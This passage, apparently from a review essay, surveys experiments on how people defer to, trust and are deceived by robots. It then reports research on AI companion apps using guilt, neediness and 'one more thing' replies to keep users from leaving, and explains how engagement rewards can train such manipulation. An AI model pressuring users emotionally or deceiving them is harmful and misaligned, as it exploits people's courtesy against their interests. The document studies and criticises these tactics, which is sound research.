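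This comparison, which Milgram's subway study had left open, suggests that robots receive less courtesy than humans do. However, participants only imagined the human, and they did so right after watching a video of a robot. People may also overstate how kind they would be to a delivery worker. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in earlier experiments that Babel and colleagues review, where people were less willing to help robots than humans, even when the robot's task was more urgent.

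The highest figure in the table is for a polite robot when participants had been warned not to expect it to yield. An operator could therefore gain priority by changing what people expect, perhaps with a notice in the lobby, as well as by making the robot more polite. Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to start seeing service robots more as equals, partly because a robot may act on behalf of a person. A customer waiting for dinner has some claim on the lift, but so does a resident carrying shopping, and the company profits if the resident gives way. The researchers also say that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without consequences such as shame. Participants who had meant to go first but saw the robot drive in anyway accepted the robot much less than those who had agreed to wait.

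### Manners people expect from a robot

*Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) reports interviews about politeness with seventeen German speakers, most of them students. They sat with a Furhat, a robot head with a lifelike face, for the part about robots. Several described politeness between people as a way to spare somebody's feelings or avoid embarrassing them. They mostly expected the robot's politeness to be functional and follow rules, without the tact they expected from a person.

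Such expectations may explain why a robot can sound wrong when it imitates human tact. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 people online videos in which someone asked a robot to do something improper, such as tampering with a colleague's payment or playing a prank. Participants thought it more appropriate for the robot to object in direct, formal language than to drop hints or talk like a friend. Some found the indirect versions uncanny or irritating. The experiment repeated a laboratory study of 31 students at an engineering university and supported its result in a larger and more varied sample, although the same researcher led both studies.

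People seem to apply some human rules to robots. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a scavenger hunt in which some players met a robot that cheated and made loud noises. These players judged the robot more harshly than a control group did, and the two groups also differed in trust, enjoyment and discomfort.

People also make allowances for provocation. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024), 24 students each sat next to a researcher who played a café customer while the humanoid robot Pepper served them both. Each student watched all four combinations of a polite or rude customer and a polite or rude robot. In one scene, the customer sneered at the coffee and Pepper told him to leave as soon as he had finished.

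On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated a rude robot's fairness at 1.8 when the customer had been polite and at 3.1 when he had been rude. Its rating for justifiable behaviour rose from 1.9 to 3.2. Both effects are large. The students still considered the robot impolite, rating its politeness below 2 in both cases. One wrote that they liked the robot for standing up for itself.

These students were taking a course in human-robot interaction and had programmed Pepper before, so they knew well what it was. They were also onlookers, and the customer Pepper scolded might have judged it differently. Their answers are still relevant to the idea that the risk of a rebuke keeps people's conduct in check, because they gave Pepper much of the leeway they might give a waiter, even though it had nothing to lose by snapping at a customer.

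A robot can also put people in an awkward position by being humble. Robohub's *People favour expressive communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* describes BERT2, a humanoid kitchen assistant at the University of Bristol that apologised for a mistake and put on a sad face. Most users preferred it to a more efficient robot that made fewer errors, although BERT2 took 50% longer. At the end, BERT2 asked each participant for the job of kitchen assistant, and they could answer only yes or no. Some were reluctant to answer. They were in much the same position as the customer of Goffman's street salesman, who buys to avoid a scene, though the job was imaginary and they lost nothing by saying yes.

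### Pressure from a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines alongside several of his assistants, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with them at least once. Conforming is often sensible, because several people who agree are usually more reliable than one, and dissent can be embarrassing.

Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated the line test with three Nao robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). The 60 adults yielded to a group of people but not to the robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, were more susceptible. They got 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

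Adults can yield to robots too when the right answer is less obvious. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Nicole Salomons and colleagues had 30 people play a game with three small robots in which no answer was objectively correct. Participants who saw the robots' answers before finalizing their own switched to the robots' choice 29% of the time, compared with 6% in a control group that did not see them. Many participants stopped conforming after the robots chose badly, which suggests they had conformed more because they trusted the robots' judgement than out of politeness.

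The two studies are compatible. Adults can see which line is longer, so they have little reason to consult a robot, and they don't seem to mind contradicting one. In an ambiguous game, however, the robots' opinion might be useful. The children's errors are harder to explain because they could usually see the right answer too. They may have trusted the robots' competence or not wanted to disagree with the group.

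People who agree have normally made separate judgements, but three robots running the same software have made only one, and their owner can produce a majority by buying more robots. A single robot does not create this norm gap. Neither experiment compared participants who were told that the robots shared a program with participants who were told that they did not, so neither shows whether people allow for the shared software.

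Exclusion by robots can affect how people later behave towards each other. In *A Carryover Effect in HRI* (2022), Hadas Erel, Elior Carsenti and Oren Zuckerman used a ball-tossing game in which two robots that did not look human either included the participant or mostly threw to each other. Participants whom the robots had left out were afterwards more compliant with a human and chose to be physically closer to that person. Psychologists have seen people make similar efforts to win acceptance after other people exclude them. The exclusion made participants more eager to please, at least for a few minutes, whereas Sætra predicted that bad treatment by robots would make people warier of each other. Someone who makes a request right after robots have excluded a person could benefit from this eagerness.

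### Obeying the experimenter and playing along

Every participant in these studies had agreed to help researchers, and people in that position often do what they think the researchers want. Horstmann and colleagues describe two older experiments that show how strong this tendency can be. In one, a robot version of Milgram's obedience study, every participant gave the robot the maximum electric shock, although many were uncomfortable and felt compassion for it. In the other, every participant destroyed a small robot with a hammer when told to, and most giggled or laughed as they did it.

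Obedience to the experimenter's instructions cannot explain why people left Nao on, since the experimenter had suggested or ordered switching it off. Obedience may even have hidden some courtesy, particularly in Eindhoven, where the order came over the walkie-talkie and everybody carried it out. A subtler and more troublesome objection is that the robot belonged to the laboratory, so participants could reasonably take its plea as a hint about what the researchers hoped to see. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether "you can switch off the robot" had sounded like a request or a free choice. The answers averaged close to the middle of the scale and varied widely, so participants evidently disagreed about what the experimenter wanted.

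Some may also have been playing along, in the way Clark and Fischer describe. The two who wanted to see if Nao would carry on talking seem to have been enjoying a performance. Other details fit a real dilemma better. In the German study, people who liked the robot more reported slightly more stress after the decision, and in the Hungarian one, tension was associated with granting the request. But neither finding settles the matter, because a person can feel tense simply because an experimenter is waiting behind a partition.

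None of the switch-off experiments reminded participants that a researcher had scripted the robot's plea. Such a reminder might have shown who was playing along. The closest test was the businesslike version of Nao, which behaved like a machine for ten minutes before it protested. People were not significantly more willing to switch it off.

Residents' motives may matter little to a delivery robot's operator at first, because the robot gets the lift whether they feel pity, curiosity or a wish to be a good research subject, but motives matter more over time. Curiosity should fade after a few encounters, and residents outside an experiment have no researcher to please. Pity could last longer, or turn to annoyance once residents hear the same plea every evening.

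### From the laboratory to streets and homes

Participants were randomly assigned to hear Nao's protest or not, so the 28-point gap is strong evidence that the protest changed what people did in the laboratory. The percentages themselves generalize poorly to other people and settings. Almost all of the German students who met Nao had university entrance qualifications, and none of the Hungarian students had met a humanoid robot before. A shopper in a hurry may ignore a robot that a student would stop to listen to.

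The setting also affects how much of a burden courtesy is and who can refuse. A participant who leaves Nao on goes home a few minutes later, while the owner of a household robot has to live with it and pay for the electricity. Horstmann and colleagues recommend repeating the test in homes and workplaces, and comparing people who switch a robot off after every use with people who don't. Anybody on a pavement can avoid the question by walking on, which a participant in front of a laboratory table can hardly do. Avoiding a robot is harder at a lift. Babel and colleagues warn that an assertive robot could harm older people who need the lift or people who cannot stand for long, a risk that participants watching a video don't face.

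The older experiments also tested robots with much more limited speech, so the compliance rates from 2007 and 2018 may not hold for newer robots. iCat, Nao and Pepper spoke lines from a script or protocol, and a researcher chose when. A robot that runs on a language model can answer "why should I?", offer a different reason when the first one fails, and adjust its tone to the person in front of it. These abilities might raise compliance well above a third. They might also lower it, because many of Mott's participants disliked a robot that spoke too much like a person, and people who talk to chatbots every day may no longer be surprised when a machine pleads.

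Small courtesies can add up outside the laboratory in ways that a single session can't measure. Suppose a delivery robot politely asks 50 residents of a building each day to let it take the lift first, and 68% agree and wait 30 seconds each. Together they give the delivery company 17 minutes of their time every day, though each resident loses too little to complain about. The online study tested only a single spoken request, so we can't tell from it whether 68% would still agree in the second month.

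## Experiments on misplaced trust and robot deception

Following a robot through a smoky building or opening a locked door for one can be far riskier than letting a delivery robot take the lift, which delays a resident by half a minute. Researchers have staged both of the riskier situations. Many people followed the robot even after it had made a mistake, and many let it in even when they suspected it might be carrying a bomb. People judge a robot much more harshly once they believe it has deceived them on purpose.

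Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability or purpose justifies. It is hard to identify from behaviour alone, because people may also go along with a robot out of politeness, curiosity or a sensible guess that it is right.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a staged fire run by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Forty-two volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

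The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in the other direction and had exit signs.

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report that 27 of 29 people followed a robot or stayed with it after it had made a mistake, and all 13 followed it when it had made none. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

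Wagner and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would be less willing to follow a robot after seeing it fail. In their model, the risk of relying on a robot is the loss a person would suffer if it failed, multiplied by the probability that it will fail. People rely on the robot only if that risk is below what they will tolerate. Suppose someone would lose 100 points by taking a wrong turn in a fire. If she thinks the robot fails one time in ten, her risk is 10. If she has just watched it get lost and now thinks it fails half the time, her risk is 50, and she should be much less willing to follow it.

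The volunteers may have thought the robot was unlikely to fail because they saw no connection between its getting lost earlier and its knowing the way out, although most said they had noticed the mistake. They may also have thought they had little to lose, as several attributed the danger to the experiment and others smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Or they may not have weighed the risks at all, as many had not noticed the exit sign and had attended almost entirely to the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that a person who doesn't realise she has a choice is not trusting anyone in their sense of the word. When they asked, 81% of the volunteers said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers regard this as reasoning after the fact.

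Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in by, so a back exit was a reasonable suggestion. The experiment is stronger evidence that the robot's earlier errors hardly mattered than that people trusted it too much. It also had no group with a human guide who had got lost in the same way, so it can't show whether people are more forgiving of robots than of each other.

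### Why people abandoned the same robot on a screen

In the online versions, a robot's errors made people much less likely to use it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, let people choose whether to use a robot guide to get out of a virtual maze. In one version, a fast exit earned up to $1 on top of about $2 in pay, and 30% fewer people chose the robot after a single bad round. In another, participants had to imagine that they would survive only if they got out in time, and the drop was 50%. A later simulation, in which the robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency, also produced a large drop. The staged fire was an attempt to reproduce that result with a real robot.

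Stakes alone don't explain the difference, because the people who abandoned the robot were sitting safely at their computers. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people become compliant in emergencies and focus on the most obvious way out. Another possible reason is that the online program asked participants whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could decline, whereas the robot in the corridor only pointed. Running the smoke experiment with an explicit question would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

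Other people's behaviour may matter more than the robot's record. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which a robot offered to lead participants to an exit on the right. Among participants, 75% followed the robot if it had made no mistakes and 60% if it had made one. When they saw a crowd running to the left, only 45% followed a robot that had made no mistakes, and fewer than 12% followed one that had. Robots that stayed in place and directed people to the next robot were less effective, with at most 27% of participants following their directions. The volunteers in the Georgia smoke experiment had no fleeing crowd to copy, which may be one reason so many followed the robot's directions.

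Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants thought was a different experiment. They tested 112 people across several versions of the experiment, and 95% followed a robot to an exit that was further away and less familiar. People in real fires often ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know, so the robot may have overcome a habit that leads to deaths.

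That is a reason to want people to follow evacuation robots. Wagner recommends that these robots behave with authority, but only after their developers have shown that the robots will do no harm. A human fire warden who shouts "this way" usually knows the building and has to get out of it too. The robot's authority came from its lights, its arms and the words on its side, and any manufacturer can add those to a robot that has no information about where the fire is.

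### Strange requests from a faulty robot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested overtrust in a calmer setting. Participants met a home companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. It then asked them to do unusual things, such as throwing away someone else's unopened letters and pouring orange juice into a potted plant. People who had seen the robot make mistakes rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to do what it asked.

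The request mattered more, particularly whether its effects could be undone. A letter can be retrieved from the bin, unlike orange juice poured into soil. This suggests that participants considered the consequences and gave little weight to the robot's competence. They may have thought that a robot in somebody's home was passing on the owner's wishes, in which case its clumsiness at other tasks would hardly matter. Guests might reason the same way about an odd instruction from their host's child.

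People may also be more likely to obey a robot that is in the room with them. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and co-workers in which people were willing to throw books in the rubbish when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it told them by video from another room. Social pressure would explain this difference, since it is easier to ignore somebody on a screen, whereas poor judgement about robots would not obviously explain it.

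### A robot at a locked door

The participants in these experiments all knew they were taking part in research. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) instead placed a robot outside a locked Harvard student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out, and in others it posed as a cookie delivery robot.

| Who the robot asked, and for what | Helped the robot |
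|---|---|
| One person, to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| One person, to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| A group, to enter | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| One person, to enter with a cookie delivery | 76% |

The cookies made the most telling difference. About one in five students who were alone let the plain robot in, compared with about three in four when it seemed to be delivering cookies. Deliveries are normal at a student residence, so the disguise gave people a reason to stop wondering why the robot was there. Human intruders use the same trick, but a person who sends a robot can stay far from the door, where someone might question them, remember their face or call the police.

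Groups may have let the robot in more often than individuals partly because any one member could open the door. If each member of a group of three were only as willing as a lone student, 46% of groups would let the robot in. The observed rate was higher, but with only 14 groups, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 45% and 88%. Booth and colleagues also conclude that people were as likely to let the robot in as out. With 26 people in total, it would be safer to say that they could not detect a difference.

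Fifteen of the individuals and groups thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them helped it anyway. This result does not fit easily with Booth and colleagues' definition of overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive or carry risk, because people who suspected a bomb evidently did not hold that belief with much confidence. They may have thought a bomb was possible but very unlikely, or felt awkward refusing. Vice's *Would You Trust This Robot If It Gave You a Cookie* reports another reason from the follow-up interviews, in which one participant said she had let the robot in so that she could film it for Snapchat.

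Her motive for letting the robot in made no difference to the building's security, but it does affect what might prevent the next admission. A warning about dangerous robots could help residents who haven't thought of the danger, but it would do little for those who had already thought of it and opened the door anyway. Booth and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human stranger carrying cookies, so it is unclear whether a robot is more or less likely to be let in than a person.

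### Did participants just assume they were safe?

The volunteers who thought the smoke was part of the experiment were right. Ethics committees do not let researchers put people in real danger, and participants know or guess this, so they may have been trusting the university rather than the robot. Wagner adds that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly on a campus, so researchers have to finish within a few days.

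Wagner and colleagues say that participants followed the robot whether or not the experiment had seemed realistic to them. This is only weak evidence that they weren't obeying just because they doubted the fire was real, since hardly anyone refused and there was almost no variation to explain. The online experiments are more informative because their participants were in no danger and still abandoned a faulty robot in large numbers, so feeling safe doesn't by itself make people obedient. However, those participants also had no experimenter in the building whose robot they might have felt obliged to follow.

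The students at the locked door are the best evidence against the objection because they had not signed up for a study. But they were at a university, where an unfamiliar robot is quite likely to be a research project. People might trust the same robot less outside a bank or an embassy.

People also make the assumption described in this objection when they are outside a laboratory. Shoppers who pass a security robot in a shopping centre assume that somebody responsible has tested it and knows where it is. Like Goffman's pedestrians, they rely on normal appearances, and they seldom have any other evidence. The assumption is sound in a laboratory, because a committee has reviewed the procedure. Residents who find a robot at their front door have no such guarantee, but the experiments suggest that many will behave as if they had one.

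### Which deceptions people condemn

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge robots that deceive. They gave each of 498 people recruited online one of three short stories. Each story matched one of the kinds of deception that Danaher distinguishes.

In the story about external state deception, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. The robot says he will be back soon, although he died about three years ago. In the story about hidden state deception, Alex rents a holiday house in an area with a recent string of robberies. The robot housekeeper seems able only to clean, but it also records video while Alex is in the house. In the story about superficial state deception, researchers place a robot among the staff of a home goods shop. While carrying a couch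 with a worker called Anita, the robot says that it will be sore tomorrow and that they aren't paid enough. Anita worries about the robot, tells it to stop, and gets another worker to help instead.

| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
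| Secretly filmed Alex | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Complained to Anita of soreness it could not feel | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People condemned the secret filming most, as one would expect from Danaher's theory. More than half of the readers called the shop robot's display of feeling deceptive, and readers on average disapproved of it, although Danaher thinks such displays usually aren't deception at all. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the shop robot than about the other cases, since philosophers argue over it, but 38 people answered "not sure" for the shop robot, 38 for the care robot and 32 for the secret filming.

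Readers rated the lie to Maria as slightly more deceptive than the robot's complaints to Anita, yet they approved of the lie on balance because most saw a good reason for it. When the researchers asked how they would justify the robot's conduct, 98 of the 169 people who read about Maria said the lie spared her feelings or prevented harm, and only 10 said nothing could justify it. Of the 166 who read about the shop robot, 44 said it was trying to bond with its co-workers, and 38 found its conduct unjustifiable.

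The story about Alex mentioned the robberies, which offered readers an excuse for the filming, but only 23 of 161 used robbery or safety to defend it. Another 15 suggested that the video might be for checking the robot's cleaning, and 58 said the filming had no justification.

The stories also led readers to blame different people. Asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 readers of the filming story named the owner or manager of the house, while most readers of the other two stories named nobody. In the shop story, researchers had placed the robot to see how the staff would adjust to it, but only one reader named the researchers, compared with 17 who named Anita or her co-workers. People seem to look for a human culprit when a robot records, since somebody must want the video. A robot that complains about its back seems more like the source of its own remarks, so whoever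 wrote them can escape blame.

The ranking may reflect the particular stories as much as the kinds of deception. The lie to Maria was kind, and the recording of Alex had no stated purpose. Readers might have approved of a robot that secretly monitored Maria for falls, but surely not of one that lied to sell her something. Rosero and colleagues wrote only one story for each kind, so they could not separate the method of deception from its motive. Only 60% to 72% of readers, depending on the story, clearly identified the intended behaviour as the one they were judging.

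### Condemning a deception and acting on it

The story told Rosero's participants about the camera, but Alex did not know about it. The survey therefore measures how people react to a hidden recording once they have learned of it, which many people recorded this way never do. The low approval gives an owner a reason to avoid getting caught, which protects people less than a reason not to film would.

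People's opinions of a robot also poorly predict how they act around it. Salem's participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but still carried out its requests. In the maze with the cash bonus, people who said they had lost trust in the robot often kept using it because they thought poor guidance was better than none. Wagner reports that recordings of evacuees' movements often conflict with their own accounts. A reader who strongly disapproves of the housekeeper robot might still book the house if it were cheap and the listing mentioned a "smart cleaning system".

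Still, stories let researchers ask about situations they couldn't ethically stage, such as filming strangers in holiday homes or lying to people with dementia. The survey also had 498 participants, far more than any of the experiments with physical robots. It is good evidence of what people think robots and their owners ought to do. But to learn what being deceived by a robot is like, researchers have to deceive somebody, usually about something harmless.

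### One false tip after nine good ones

*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants. Each sat at a table with two small robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. On a tablet, participants tried to follow an ace as it was shuffled among three cards, then bet a chocolate coin on where it was. One robot was the dealer and played against them. The other was an adviser and pressed a button to show which card it recommended.

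For half of the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right nine times and then wrong in the final double-or-nothing round, so they lost all their winnings. The two robots then turned to each other and bobbed up and down in celebration. The researchers did not ask directly about cheating, to avoid suggesting it.

Sixteen of the 24 people who got the false tip said in interviews that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One said the adviser had "back-stabbed" her, and another called it a scam. Only two thought the adviser had made a mistake. The group also expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general than the other group, on all three scales of a standard questionnaire. On two of these scales the difference was large, at about one standard deviation. The researchers had matched the groups on their attitudes to robots beforehand,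 so an existing dislike is unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparison makes it hard to tell what caused the resentment. The people who got the false tip also lost their coins and watched two robots celebrate, while the other group had a winning streak. No group had an adviser that made an honest mistake and drooped afterwards. Some of the hostility might therefore be ordinary annoyance at losing at the last moment. The interviews suggest that losing was not the only cause, but participants gave the interviews and filled in the questionnaires soon after the loss. Heimann Saadon and colleagues accept that the effect may be temporary.

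With those reservations, this is the most direct evidence so far on Sætra's prediction that deception by robots will make people less trusting. Distrust of one desk lamp spread to robots in general. No one has tested whether it would also spread to other people.

People were angry over a few chocolates, yet those in the smoke-filled corridor forgave a robot that had wasted their time and might have led them into danger. This is surprising because higher stakes would normally make people less forgiving. But the robot that drove in circles seemed to be malfunctioning, whereas the false tip followed by a joint celebration looked like a plot. The experiments also measured different things. The Georgia researchers recorded where people went, and Heimann Saadon and colleagues recorded what people thought. The chocolate experiment ended after ten rounds, so nobody knows how many of those who felt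 betrayed would have taken the adviser's next tip, which would have been sensible after nine correct answers out of ten.

### Cheating and teasing in plain sight

Cheating can make a robot seem more engaging or intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an experiment by Elaine Short and co-workers, *No Fair!!* (2010), in which people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. In some rounds, the robot lost but declared itself the winner. Players found the cheating robot more engaging than a fair one and credited it with greater mental abilities. Daniel Ullman and colleagues (2014) showed people a game in which either a human or a robot cheated. Viewers considered both cheaters less trustworthy, but cheating made only the robot seem more intelligent.

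The adviser that gave a false tip, by contrast, struck people as less competent than an honest one. Heimann Saadon and colleagues think people felt too betrayed to admire it. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differed. An adviser's job is to give good advice, so a bad tip counts against its competence whatever the motive. A robot that falsely claims to have won at rock-paper-scissors has not failed at anything, and breaking a rule for its own benefit suggests that it understands the rule. Its opponent could also see the cheating at once, could laugh or object, and lost nothing.

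Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) studied deception as part of entertainment in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*. Turkish ice cream sellers are known for holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away several times as the customer reaches for it, before handing it over. The researchers fitted a robot arm with a 55-centimetre rod and a magnetic cone, and programmed five such tricks. They recruited 91 people, who were not told to expect teasing, and analysed the answers of 90. Each of the 90 received one cone with the tricks and one without.

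Participants found the teasing robot much more enjoyable and engaging, and slightly more competent. But they also rated it as much less reliable, less transparent and less benevolent, and felt less safe with it. The routine's length made no significant difference to these ratings.

The drop in perceived safety may have little to do with deception, because a robot arm that swings a rod past someone's hand is alarming anyway. To separate the effect of deception from that of movement, the researchers would have needed an arm that moved just as fast without dodging. The lower reliability score is also unsurprising, because the robot had repeatedly failed to hand over a cone. But a participant who rates such a robot as unreliable and enjoys it has understood the game and is not necessarily worse off.

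The results on money are weaker. People who saw the longest routine said they would pay $9.87 for an ice cream from the teasing robot and $4.59 for one from the straightforward robot, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. These answers were very noisy. All three groups received the same plain handover, but one valued it at $8.06 and the other two at about $4.50.

Teasing of this sort hardly exploits a norm, because what makes it safe between people also applies when a robot does it. The customer can see the trick, which lasts less than a minute or so and ends with an ice cream. By contrast, the secretly filming housekeeper's deception is invisible, has no obvious end and gives the guest nothing. Awareness of the deception seems to explain more of the difference between the two cases than the stakes do, although no experiment has varied awareness and stakes separately.

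### Apologising for a lie

When a robot loses someone's trust through an error, the timing of its attempt to regain that trust matters. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot that had earlier led people on a detour by mistake could regain their trust by apologising or promising to do better, but only if it did so when it next asked them to follow it. The same words straight after the mistake did not help, perhaps because people remembered the detour better than the apology or promise by the time they had to decide whether to follow.

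*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, examined what happens after a robot lies. In an online driving simulation, participants had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police. The assistant then gave one of several responses, such as saying only that it was sorry, admitting that it had deceived them, apologising with a show of emotion, or explaining that it had lied to stop them from driving recklessly.

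None of the apologies fully restored trust, but a simple "I am sorry" that did not mention a lie worked best. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people assume a robot's false statement is a system error, and an apology that doesn't admit to lying lets them keep believing that. When the robot told participants it had lied, explaining why worked best.

This assumption is usually reasonable, because most false statements by machines have been errors. It is also a courtesy that Goffman described, letting an embarrassing lapse pass as an accident. A person who passes off a lie as an honest mistake has to keep the story consistent and may give himself away. A robot can say the same three words without any sign of guilt, and the company behind it has a commercial reason not to disclose more.

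## Tests of whether AI models learn to use social norms against people

Researchers scripted most of the pleas and apologies that robots made in these experiments. A conversational AI may learn similar tactics without a script if its company rewards it for pleasing people or keeping them talking, because guilt or flattery may earn that reward. In tests, several companion apps often tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, and chatbots protected users' self-image more than human advisers did. It is less certain that rewards produced these behaviors, because the clearest evidence for that comes from simulated users.

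### How a reward can favour pressure

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually score its replies and adjust it so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, users' thumbs-up ratings, or how long people keep chatting. Courtesy can affect all of these, because people tend to answer questions they are asked and may hesitate to mark down someone who has been kind. A reply that draws on these habits can therefore score well even if it does the user no good. Because the model learned from human writing, it will probably produce such replies now and then, which is enough for training to reinforce them.

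Suppose a companion app's model answers 100 goodbyes. It says goodbye back to 50 users, and 5 of them write again. It tells the other 50 that it will be lonely, and 25 write again, 5 because they wanted to anyway and 20 because silence seems unkind. If the model earns one point whenever a user writes again, the plain goodbye averages 0.1 points and the lonely one 0.5, so training makes the lonely reply more common. Once the model uses it 90% of the time, the average score has risen from 0.3 to 0.46, and the product looks more engaging on the company's charts. The whole increase comes from users who write back out of politeness, whose messages earn the same point as any others.

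The company might also lose from this. Suppose one in ten people who get the lonely reply delete the app a month later, and each deletion removes 5 points' worth of future conversation. The lonely reply then averages zero points, less than the plain goodbye. A week-long test would miss this loss because it would end before the deletions.

These numbers are invented, but companies do tune models for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In seven-day tests against a baseline, seven of the eight versions Meta released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. One signal the team modelled was whether a user wrote again within ten minutes.

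Trained annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward, and Meta used predictions of users' behaviour mainly to select training examples. Nie and colleagues found that data on users' behaviour was noisy even after extensive filtering. The higher engagement does not by itself show that the characters exploited anyone, since people also talk longer to a character that is more fun.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

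People seldom end a conversation by falling silent. Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, who studied recorded talk, described in *Opening Up Closings* (1973) how speakers negotiate the ending. One says something like "well" or "okay", which gives the other a chance to bring up anything left over, and then they exchange goodbyes. Giving someone that chance is fairly safe between people because both usually have other things to do, and friends learn to avoid a person who always has one more thing to say. A companion app can keep talking indefinitely, and its maker may earn more from advertising or subscriptions if the user stays.

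De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. A farewell appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be manipulative.

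| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 27% |
| Chai | 14% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded an answer, hinted that the user would miss something, or described the companion holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

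Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, showed none of this behaviour, so a companion app can let users leave without objecting. The audit does not show why the others objected. They may have been trained for engagement, or they may have been following written instructions. On Character.ai, for example, where users create the characters, a user may have written a possessive boyfriend who would object to a goodbye whatever the company rewarded. The audit therefore establishes that the behaviour was common in 2025, but not that any model learned it from a reward.

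Reports from 2026 suggest the problem has continued. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found substantial manipulative design in five widely used companion apps. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that resisted the end of a relationship, and its design advice covers companions that threaten suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) concludes from online companion communities that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite and give no deliberate thought to how they end. These findings don't show how often ordinary users face such pressure.

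### How long people then stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The participants then said goodbye and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

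| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Polite answers, among people who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | not coded | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 55% | 48 |
| Jessie exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 54% | 70 |
| The user owes Jessie an answer | 55 seconds | 39% | 60 |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 22% | 43 |
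| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 44% | 74 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.2 after a plain goodbye. The researchers measured enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and only curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed.

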